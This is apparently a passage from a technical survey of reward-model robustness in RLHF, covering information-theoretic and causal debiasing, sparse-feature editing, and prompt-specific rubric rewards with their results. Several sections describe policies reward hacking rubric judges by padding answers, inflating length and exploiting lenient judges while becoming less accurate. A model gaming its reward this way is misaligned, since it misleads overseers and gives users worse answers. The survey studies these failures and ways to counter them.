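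Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which also detects non-linear dependence. It is zero only when knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

$$I(p;\, x, y_1, y_2) - \lambda\, I(p;\, b)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted preference and $b$ is a label for the shortcut. For length, the label records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one.

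Neither term is practical to compute exactly. Minimising the usual Bradley–Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first. For the second, DIR trains a small classifier $q$ to guess $b$ from $H$, the difference between the two responses' hidden representations. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid H_i)\Big]$$

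The estimate is the classifier's log-probability for the correct label minus its average log-probability for labels drawn from the whole batch. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 1.10 nats. If the classifier can only guess, the estimate is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the representations so that the classifier fails.

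The constraint is stricter than requiring the reward to be invariant, because it removes information from the representations that the reward head could have ignored. It is also looser in one way, because a longer-or-shorter label can miss some of the non-linear dependence that motivated the method. For example, a reward that favours answers of medium length need not show which of two responses is longer.

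Li and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons, in which the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. An ordinary reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench. DIR reduced this only to 0.47, the lowest value among the methods tested. Part of the remaining correlation may come from differences between prompts.

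DIR had a clearer effect on policies. After PPO with DIR, a Llama policy averaged 66.2% on nine standard tests, compared with 63.3% after PPO with Skywork's own reward model. Its answers to a separate set of difficult user questions were also shorter than the original policy's (679 tokens against 754). These tests, like RM-Bench, used data that the reward model was not trained on.

### Splitting the representation without naming a shortcut

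CausalRM does not need a list of shortcuts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, a different group from the developers of GRM, convert the hidden representation into two noisy vectors. A causal factor of 128 numbers is meant to hold what determines preference, and a non-causal factor of 512 numbers is meant to hold the rest. The reward is a linear function of the causal factor alone. Training minimises

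$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{KL}}^{c} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{KL}}^{n} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}$$

- $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
- The two KL terms limit how much information each factor carries.
- $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing the original representation from both factors together, so that information left out of one has to go into the other.
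- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second head, the adversary, which tries to predict preferences from the non-causal factor. The adversary trains to reduce this loss while the rest of the model trains to increase it.

It is unclear why this would separate length from quality. A shortcut predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversary removes it from the non-causal factor too. The reconstruction loss then favours storing it in the causal factor, where the reward can use it. Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable representation can identify the causal factor if the data come from several environments in which only the shortcuts vary. But they trained each reward model on a single dataset, so the theorem does not explain their results.

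CausalRM was more accurate than an ordinary reward model in both mathematics and dialogue, and its lead was slightly larger out of distribution. On preference pairs for familiar kinds of mathematics problem, CausalRM scored 70.1% and the ordinary model 67.9%. On five other mathematics datasets, the scores were 85.6% and 83.0%. In dialogue, CausalRM led by 1.7 points on familiar data and 2.6 points on other datasets.

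To test whether reward depended on length, Yang and colleagues sorted correct mathematical solutions into buckets by length and averaged the normalised reward in each bucket. The table gives the standard deviation of these averages, along with accuracy. The distribution-matching baseline penalises differences between the distributions for short and long responses. For both this baseline and ODIN, length was specified in advance as the shortcut.

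| Method | Standard deviation across length buckets | Accuracy, familiar mathematics | Accuracy, other mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.12 | 68.8% | 83.2% |
| Distribution matching | 0.09 | 69.3% | 83.6% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.1% | 85.6% |

Using only correct solutions makes this a fairer test than a raw correlation, because length cannot be a proxy for correctness. But the solutions answer different problems, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. The other reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions, which could reflect generally lower scores on hard problems as well as a penalty for length itself.

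A constant reward would pass every test of invariance, so a good reward model also has to respond to changes that matter. Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one and left the working unchanged. CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. The results were similar when they corrected the final answer in wrong solutions.

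Compression alone was much less successful. A policy trained against InfoRM, which limits the information in a single representation, scored 49.9% on the other mathematics datasets, compared with 80.0% for the starting policy. The trained policy often left out the final answer or the box around it.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Other evidence comes from data to which researchers added a shortcut. The correct behaviour in these tests is clear, but the added shortcuts are simpler and more regular than those in ordinary comparisons.

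Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into part of the HelpSteer3 dataset. In the most heavily altered version, 80% of pairs contained the phrase, and in 70% of those it was in the chosen response. On test pairs with the phrase in the rejected response, DIR was right 86.2% of the time and an ordinary reward model 79.7%. When the phrase had instead appeared mostly in rejected responses during training, DIR was right on 92.2% of test pairs with the phrase in the rejected response and 88.0% of unaltered pairs, so it seems to have still used the phrase as a clue.

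A planted shortcut can have a large effect even when it is rare. In another experiment, 0.7% of the training pairs labelled a response in bold type as better than the same response without it. An ordinary reward model trained on these data preferred the bold version 89% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51%, but simply removing the altered pairs gave a rate within about two points of that.

To test CausalRM, Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy on familiar dialogue by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points.

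This result is surprising because the phrase predicts the training labels very well and nothing in CausalRM's loss marks it as irrelevant. The limits on information appear to be essential, since accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.0% without either KL term. It remains unexplained why these limits lead the model to discard the phrase and keep weaker evidence of quality.

### Editing a trained reward model

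In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed a named shortcut without training the reward model further. They had a language model write 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one in Markdown (with headings, lists and bold type) and one in plain text. They then used a public sparse autoencoder to break down the reward model's hidden representations into features, and looked for those that were consistently much more active for the formatted version. They set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

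Here are the average results for six reward models with 8 billion parameters, on unseen data from RM-Bench:

| RM-Bench split | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct response has better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: incorrect response has better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |

A reward model unaffected by style would score the same on all three splits. The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from length, which also varies between the benchmark's styles.

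The sparse features were necessary for this. When Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain representations, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, apparently because that difference contained information about content as well as formatting.

### Smoothness within a response

Intra-trajectory consistency, a method from June 2025, trains the reward model to give similar rewards to neighbouring partial responses, especially when the next token was highly probable. The method doesn't specify any feature to ignore.

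The reason is that a predictable token adds little information about how the response will turn out. Let $V(s)$ be the expected final reward after a partial response $s$, and let $p(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the language model writes $a$ next. Then

$$V(s) = \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, V(s,a)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the next token has a probability of 0.95, adding that token changes the expected reward by at most 0.05. An ordinary reward model learns only from complete responses and could give a routine word a much larger effect. The smoothness constraint discourages such jumps by spreading the comparison's signal over the whole response. But it doesn't rule out a length shortcut, because a reward that rises slightly with every token is also smooth.

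### When the ignored feature matters

Making a reward invariant to a feature helps only if the feature is irrelevant or nearly so. Suppose annotators give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of $w$, and the two are independent in the test pairs. A reward that ignores length then misranks a fraction $\arctan(w)/\pi$ of the pairs, or 9% when $w$ is 0.3, and more comparisons can't reduce this error. But it still misranks fewer pairs than a reward that weights both features equally, as long as $w$ is below 0.41. Assuming a feature is irrelevant can therefore be worthwhile even when this is only approximately true, if the alternative is a badly confounded reward.

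The right weight may also depend on the prompt. Length is part of quality when a user requests a one-sentence answer, or when a medical answer needs room for an important caveat. A reward completely invariant to length could not reflect whether a response met a length limit. PRISM's list of measurements also includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, so its penalty discourages a correlation between the reward and one of the main things people want.

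SteerRM provides direct evidence that a supposed shortcut can carry useful information. Sun and colleagues identified formatting features in a Skywork reward model and removed them from another reward model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard split but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the Easy split, and its average fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Its accuracy also fell by 10.4 points on the Normal split, where both responses have the same formatting, so a formatting shortcut cannot help. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu had been using the same features to judge clarity and structure.

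## Rubrics written for each prompt

A fixed list of features, like the 14 in Go and colleagues' compositional model, has to suit every prompt, so its entries are general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. A rubric written for one prompt can be much more specific. For a medical question, it can include the correct diagnosis or dose. The reward still depends on a few named features, but they change from prompt to prompt.

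### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method. A language model reads a prompt and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria, seven or eight on average. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge model then decides whether a response meets each criterion. If $v_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

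$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A response meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes. The method doesn't fit these weights to comparisons, so it needs no preference data.

One of their prompts describes a man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies a simplified version of the rubric to two invented responses. Response A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

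| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns against overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
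| **Reward** | | **0.51** | **0.49** |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward even though every verdict is correct, because in a weighted sum, passing several easy criteria can make up for failing the most important one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it rate the response from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. They used the ratings to train policies with 7 billion parameters by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

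| What the judge received besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone raised the HealthBench score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on them. But rubric training also helped on multiple-choice science questions, where it beat training on the judge's unaided ratings by up to 7% in relative terms. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked less well than using prompt-specific ones.

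Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models have trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfall criteria they write may be too vague or irrelevant to penalise bad responses.

### Comparisons with ordinary reward models

A strong judge might do well without a rubric. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the rubric's effect from the judge's by giving the same judge, Qwen3-8B, different rubrics or none.

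Their rubrics come from a second Qwen3-8B model, which they trained on 3,000 preference pairs. For each pair, a much larger model first analysed the two responses separately, quoting evidence for its assessments. It then wrote a few criteria to explain why the chosen response was better. Liu and colleagues kept only the rubrics that led a judge to the correct choice. For comparison, they trained another generator on rubrics that the larger model wrote in one step, without the analysis. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks, with the best ordinary reward model they list in the last row:

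| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, one-step rubric | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, contrastive rubric | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 70.9% | 78.3% | 81.4% |

The judge was the same in the first three rows, so the 9.4-point improvement came from the rubrics. Having criteria added 2.6 points, and writing them from a detailed contrast added another 6.8. The advantage over the ordinary reward model was greatest on RM-Bench's Hard split, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The judge with contrastive rubrics scored 81.1% there, and the ordinary model scored 44.8%. On RewardBench, the ordinary model scored higher.

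However, the generator reads both responses before it writes the criteria, so the rubric can contain much of the verdict. In one example, the user wants an executive summary, one response breaks off mid-sentence, and the first criterion is that the answer must not do so. This is a good reason to reject the response, but few people would have put it in a rubric before seeing the responses. The gain may therefore come more from comparing the responses carefully in two stages than from restricting the features.

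In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) also generate criteria for each pair of responses. An off-the-shelf language model lists the differences between the two responses, turns them into weighted criteria and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. It follows written guidelines on what kinds of criteria to prefer. An automated search improved the general guidelines, using about 2,000 labelled pairs that were not in any test benchmark.

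| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preferences | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 76.4% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 77.6% |
| Ordinary, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 79.6% | 92.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Rubric system, Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.5% | 92.4% | 89.5% | 82.6% |
| Rubric system, Qwen3-235B | 90.7% | 82.3% | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.4% |

Both ordinary models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the Qwen version was trained on 26 million comparisons. The rubric system averaged 5.0 points more than the ordinary model with the same base model, although it was behind on two of the four benchmarks. A 235-billion-parameter judge added another 6.8 points, more than half of the total 11.8-point lead. The ordinary Llama model beat the rubric system's 8-billion-parameter version on average.

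Even the 5.0 points may not all come from the rubrics. A judge that writes out its reasoning may have an advantage over a linear head even without a rubric, and Jia and colleagues report no result for Qwen3-8B judging without one.

Here too, accuracy was much higher when the judge saw the responses before writing its criteria. When the 235-billion-parameter judge wrote them from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.2% on RewardBench 2 and from 82.3% to 75.5% on the Chinese preferences.

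Jia and colleagues then trained the same policy with three different rewards. The policy averaged 68.4% on five public tests with an ordinary reward model, 69.4% when the rubric system scored each response alone, and 71.3% when it compared each response with another from the same group. Most of the gain therefore came from the pairwise comparison. The judge was again the 235-billion-parameter model, so this experiment doesn't separate the rubric's effect from the effect of using a strong judge.

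### Errors among the best responses

A rubric written in advance often gives two good responses the same score. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that failing to tell good responses apart harms training far more than errors in scoring poor ones.

Suppose the true rewards of the original policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model gives out the same range of scores but may put the responses in the wrong order. Let $g(u)$ be the true reward of a response that the reward model scores $u$. After training with a divergence penalty $\beta$, the average true reward is

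$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to high-scoring responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, responses in the reward model's top tenth make up 63% of the trained policy's output, and those in its bottom half make up 0.7%.

One faulty reward model reverses the order of the worst half of responses, and another reverses the order of the best half. Each ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and training against either produces the same KL divergence, 1.3 nats. Training against a perfect reward model would raise the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.90. The first faulty model also raises it to 0.90, but the second raises it only to 0.60. As $\beta$ shrinks further, the second model's gain disappears.

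This theory assumes that equally good responses get equal scores, so it doesn't cover reward models that favour length or style. The formula does cover bad responses that the reward model overrates, because it depends on each response's position in the reward model's ranking. The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose is mainly about telling good responses apart.

Very good responses are rare in the policy's own output, so the method takes them from stronger language models. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt. It then receives the two responses that score highest under this rubric and revises the criteria to tell them apart. Repeating this step focuses the rubric on differences between the best answers.

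In one example, the prompt describes a girl with signs of cavernous sinus thrombosis, a blood clot behind the eyes. Two responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose it and call it an emergency, and both score 18 out of 20. The revised rubric adds a criterion worth 2 points for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and one worth 1 point for naming other nerves the clot may affect. The responses then score 25 and 22 out of 27.

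Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts with different rewards. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting policies with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the base policy's responses | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Ordinary, trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 30.7% | 30.3% |
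| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Rubric revised on one pair from a weaker Gemini model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Rubric revised on one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Rubric revised on four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Rubric revised on four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The ordinary reward model did worse when trained only on another model's responses, as expected under a response shift. The revised rubrics benefited from such responses. But a rubric written from the prompt alone did no better than the ordinary reward model trained on the policy's own output, so restricting the features was not enough, and the criteria also had to tell strong answers apart.

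GPT-4.1 supplied the ordinary reward models' training labels, the rubrics and the final verdicts, which keeps the standard of quality the same. However, the ordinary models were built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubrics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

The revisions improved accuracy mainly on strong responses, where accuracy matters according to the theory. On pairs of responses by Qwen3-8B, agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% with the first rubric to 49.2% after four revisions based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses. On pairs by the weaker base model, it rose only from 66.2% to 68.9%. Ties count as errors, so agreement on strong responses can fall below 50%. In longer training runs, the policies trained on revised rubrics kept their gains for much longer, but Zhang and colleagues still saw overoptimisation near the end.

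### Judge errors and missing criteria

Rubric rewards can fail because the judge accepts responses that don't meet the criteria, or because the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. During training, three frontier models checked the policy's responses against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept and calculated what share of their weight all three frontier models rejected.

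With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes. In about a third of cases, they accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In the others, they credited a claim that the response never made explicitly, or one that was only on a related topic.

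A developer who can't afford a panel of frontier models needs another way to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

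A better judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

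Mahmoud and colleagues examined 12,956 criteria to find out why. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that rewarded avoiding errors and unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Training raised satisfaction of the first group from 27.6% to 42.5% and lowered satisfaction of the second from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the reward and the second removes less than 0.2. A policy can therefore earn more reward by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. Medical responses became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one.

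These findings are correlational. When judging without a rubric, the models were also instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer, which may have increased the preference for the original policy. But the basic problem is plausible, because it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding specific negative criteria or updating rubrics during training, but did not test these changes.

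### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same kind of failure on new data. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested it on HealthBench-Hard, which has different prompts and criteria. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supplied the gold score. The gold score rose to 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising, to 72%. After training on scientific rubrics, the gold score on another benchmark, ResearchQA, fell by about 21 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary reward models.

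They propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across prompts, so a policy can learn one trick that satisfies them everywhere. If a criterion is sometimes missing from the reward, the trick raises the reward less reliably. All the responses that GRPO compares for a prompt must share the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable.

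The table shows the average gold score late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy | Test | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | ResearchQA | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion parameters | ResearchQA | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
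| 1.7 billion parameters | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | ResearchQA | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On ResearchQA, the largest policy's score fell by 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were nearly the same, at 69.8% and 67.5%. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would therefore have given a better policy than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much.

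The limited benefit makes sense because dropout doesn't change which behaviour the rubric rewards on average. It mainly adds noise to the rewards of responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Dropout also can't add a criterion missing from the rubric.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the effect of dropout. Liu and colleagues found that deleting up to three criteria from the rubrics in an existing dataset changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 points. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together, so the shared requirement disappears half the time. At the same dropout rate, this improved the gold score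 more than removing criteria individually.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum. A policy that misses the crucial decision can recover the points by adding easy advice, as response A did in the bicarbonate example. The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out dangers, investigating and deciding what to do next. A group earns its weight only if the response meets all of its criteria:

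$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in k} v_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. Each group also has a failure clause, a mistake that cancels its credit whatever else the response contains.

Grouping criteria changes how much a policy gains from learning to meet one of them. Suppose a group has four criteria, each with a weight of 1, and the policy meets each independently of the others. In a plain sum, meeting a criterion adds 1 point. In a group, it adds 4 points if the response also meets the other three, and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is therefore 2.9 points if the policy meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only 0.5 if it meets each half the time. As a result, a policy gains little from learning an isolated fact until it often meets the other criteria in the group.

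Grouping alone might not change the scores on the bicarbonate rubric. Suppose one group covers the dose, the reason for it and the warning, and a second covers the calculation and the patient's condition. Response A still scores 0.51 because it meets all of the second group, and response B still scores 0.49 because it meets all of the first. If the second group also has a failure clause for recommending the full 780 mEq at once, response A scores 0 and response B keeps its 0.49.

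The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each case, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
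| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the resulting policy wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric policy's answer was about half as long and met both. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 29.5 to 45.8.

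Several controls support the explanation. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Increasing the divergence penalty helped only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss, so grouping is not the only way to avoid a plain sum.

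*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports a test that requires no training. It edits the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measures how each reward changes, in points:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Criteria grouped unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

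The weighted sum rewards an answer for mentioning things and barely penalises it for omitting the most important advice. ProRubric is better, particularly at penalising the needless test, but it still adds up credit across groups, so an answer could make up for a missing recommendation by naming one more item. A failure clause helps only if someone has anticipated the mistake.

ProRubric's appropriateness score is still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. Fine-tuning on example responses from the same collection of rubrics, with no reinforcement learning, produced a model that scored above the untrained one. This suggests that optimising against the rubric causes much of the drop.

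The damage depends on the task. Two judge models, working without a rubric, preferred the untrained policy's medical answers to those of the policy trained with the weighted sum in 66% and 94% of comparisons. In science they disagreed completely, and in writing they preferred the trained policy almost every time. Averaged over seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 39.2 before training, 45.6 with the weighted sum and 46.9 with ProRubric.

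## What a restricted reward model cannot express

A structural prior that excludes a feature people care about causes an error that more comparisons can't remove. Whether the restriction is still worthwhile depends on how much people care about the missing feature and how accurately an unrestricted model could learn its weight.

### Leaving out a feature that matters

In the earlier two-feature example, quality and length have a correlation of 0.95 in the training pairs. Suppose annotators give quality a weight of $a$ and length a weight of $w$, and the developer leaves length out of the reward model. The best-fitting weight for a single feature is its covariance with the true reward divided by its variance, a standard formula that *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) also uses. Here it gives quality a weight of $a + 0.95w$. Quality absorbs most of length's weight because the longer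 response is usually also the better one.

For a pair whose responses differ by $q$ in quality and $l$ in length, the error in the predicted reward difference is

$$(aq + wl) - (a + 0.95w)\,q = w\,(l - 0.95q)$$

The average squared error is $0.0975w^2$ on pairs like those in training. It rises to about $1.90w^2$ when quality and length are independent, because quality no longer predicts length.

On the other side is the variance that the restriction saves. By the earlier formula, estimating both weights from $n$ comparisons gives a variance of about $20.5 \times 4/n$ on independent test pairs, and estimating only the weight on quality gives $4/n$. The saving is $19.5 \times 4/n$, or $78/n$. Dropping length therefore gives the smaller error when

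$$1.90w^2 < \frac{78}{n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < \frac{41}{w^2}$$

With $w = 0.1$, the restricted model does better below roughly 4,100 comparisons and worse above that. This threshold is about 460 with $w = 0.3$ and about 46,000 with $w = 0.03$.

The break-even point is the same for any correlation in the test pairs. On pairs like those in training, dropping length adds $0.0975w^2$ to the squared error and removes $4/n$, so the break-even point is again $41/w^2$ comparisons. This is because dropping a feature helps when its true weight is smaller than the standard error of the full model's estimate, which for length is $\sqrt{41/n}$. The distribution shift changes how far apart the two models' errors are, but not which one is smaller. With 1,000 comparisons and $w = 0.1$, the total squared error on pairs like those in training is 0.005 for the restricted model and 0.008 for the full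 model. On pairs where quality and length are independent, it is 0.023 for the restricted model and 0.082 for the full model.

The factor of 4 in the variance is accurate only when reward differences are small. Larger differences make each comparison less informative, which raises the break-even point by about 6% for a quality weight of 0.4 and $w = 0.1$. The calculation also assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that their true reward is a weighted sum of the two features, and that the reward model measures both features exactly.

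Exact measurement is the least realistic of these assumptions, and dropping it can reverse the conclusion about large datasets. In the earlier example with a slightly noisy quality feature, the flexible model still puts a weight of 0.48 on length after unlimited comparisons, even though annotators cared only about quality. Its squared error on independent test pairs is 0.51, compared with 0.09 for a model without length. Even with unlimited data, leaving length out is better until the true weight on length reaches 0.48.

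A real developer doesn't know $w$, and a language model has thousands of features instead of two. But the calculation explains why frozen backbones in the earlier results did relatively well with few comparisons and gained little from 50 times as many.

### What a finite list of criteria can miss

Gupta and colleagues prove a much broader limit. Take any fixed list of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_m$, each of which assigns a number to every prompt and response. Some true reward $R$ exists that is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them, so the best weighted sum does no better than guessing the average reward every time:

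$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R - \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i c_i - \beta\Big)^2\Big] = \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The proof treats functions of the prompt and response as vectors, with covariance as the inner product. The list covers at most $m$ directions, but the space has far more because there are far more than $m$ possible responses. Any function along one of the remaining directions is a reward the list does not cover.

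For example, suppose length is the only criterion, lengths are distributed symmetrically around their average, and people prefer answers of medium length, so that the true reward is $-l^2$, where $l$ is an answer's length minus the average. The reward has no correlation with $l$, because answers equally far above and below the average are equally bad. A curved function of length would still predict the reward without error. The weighted sum therefore causes the failure, and the developer could fix it without adding a criterion.

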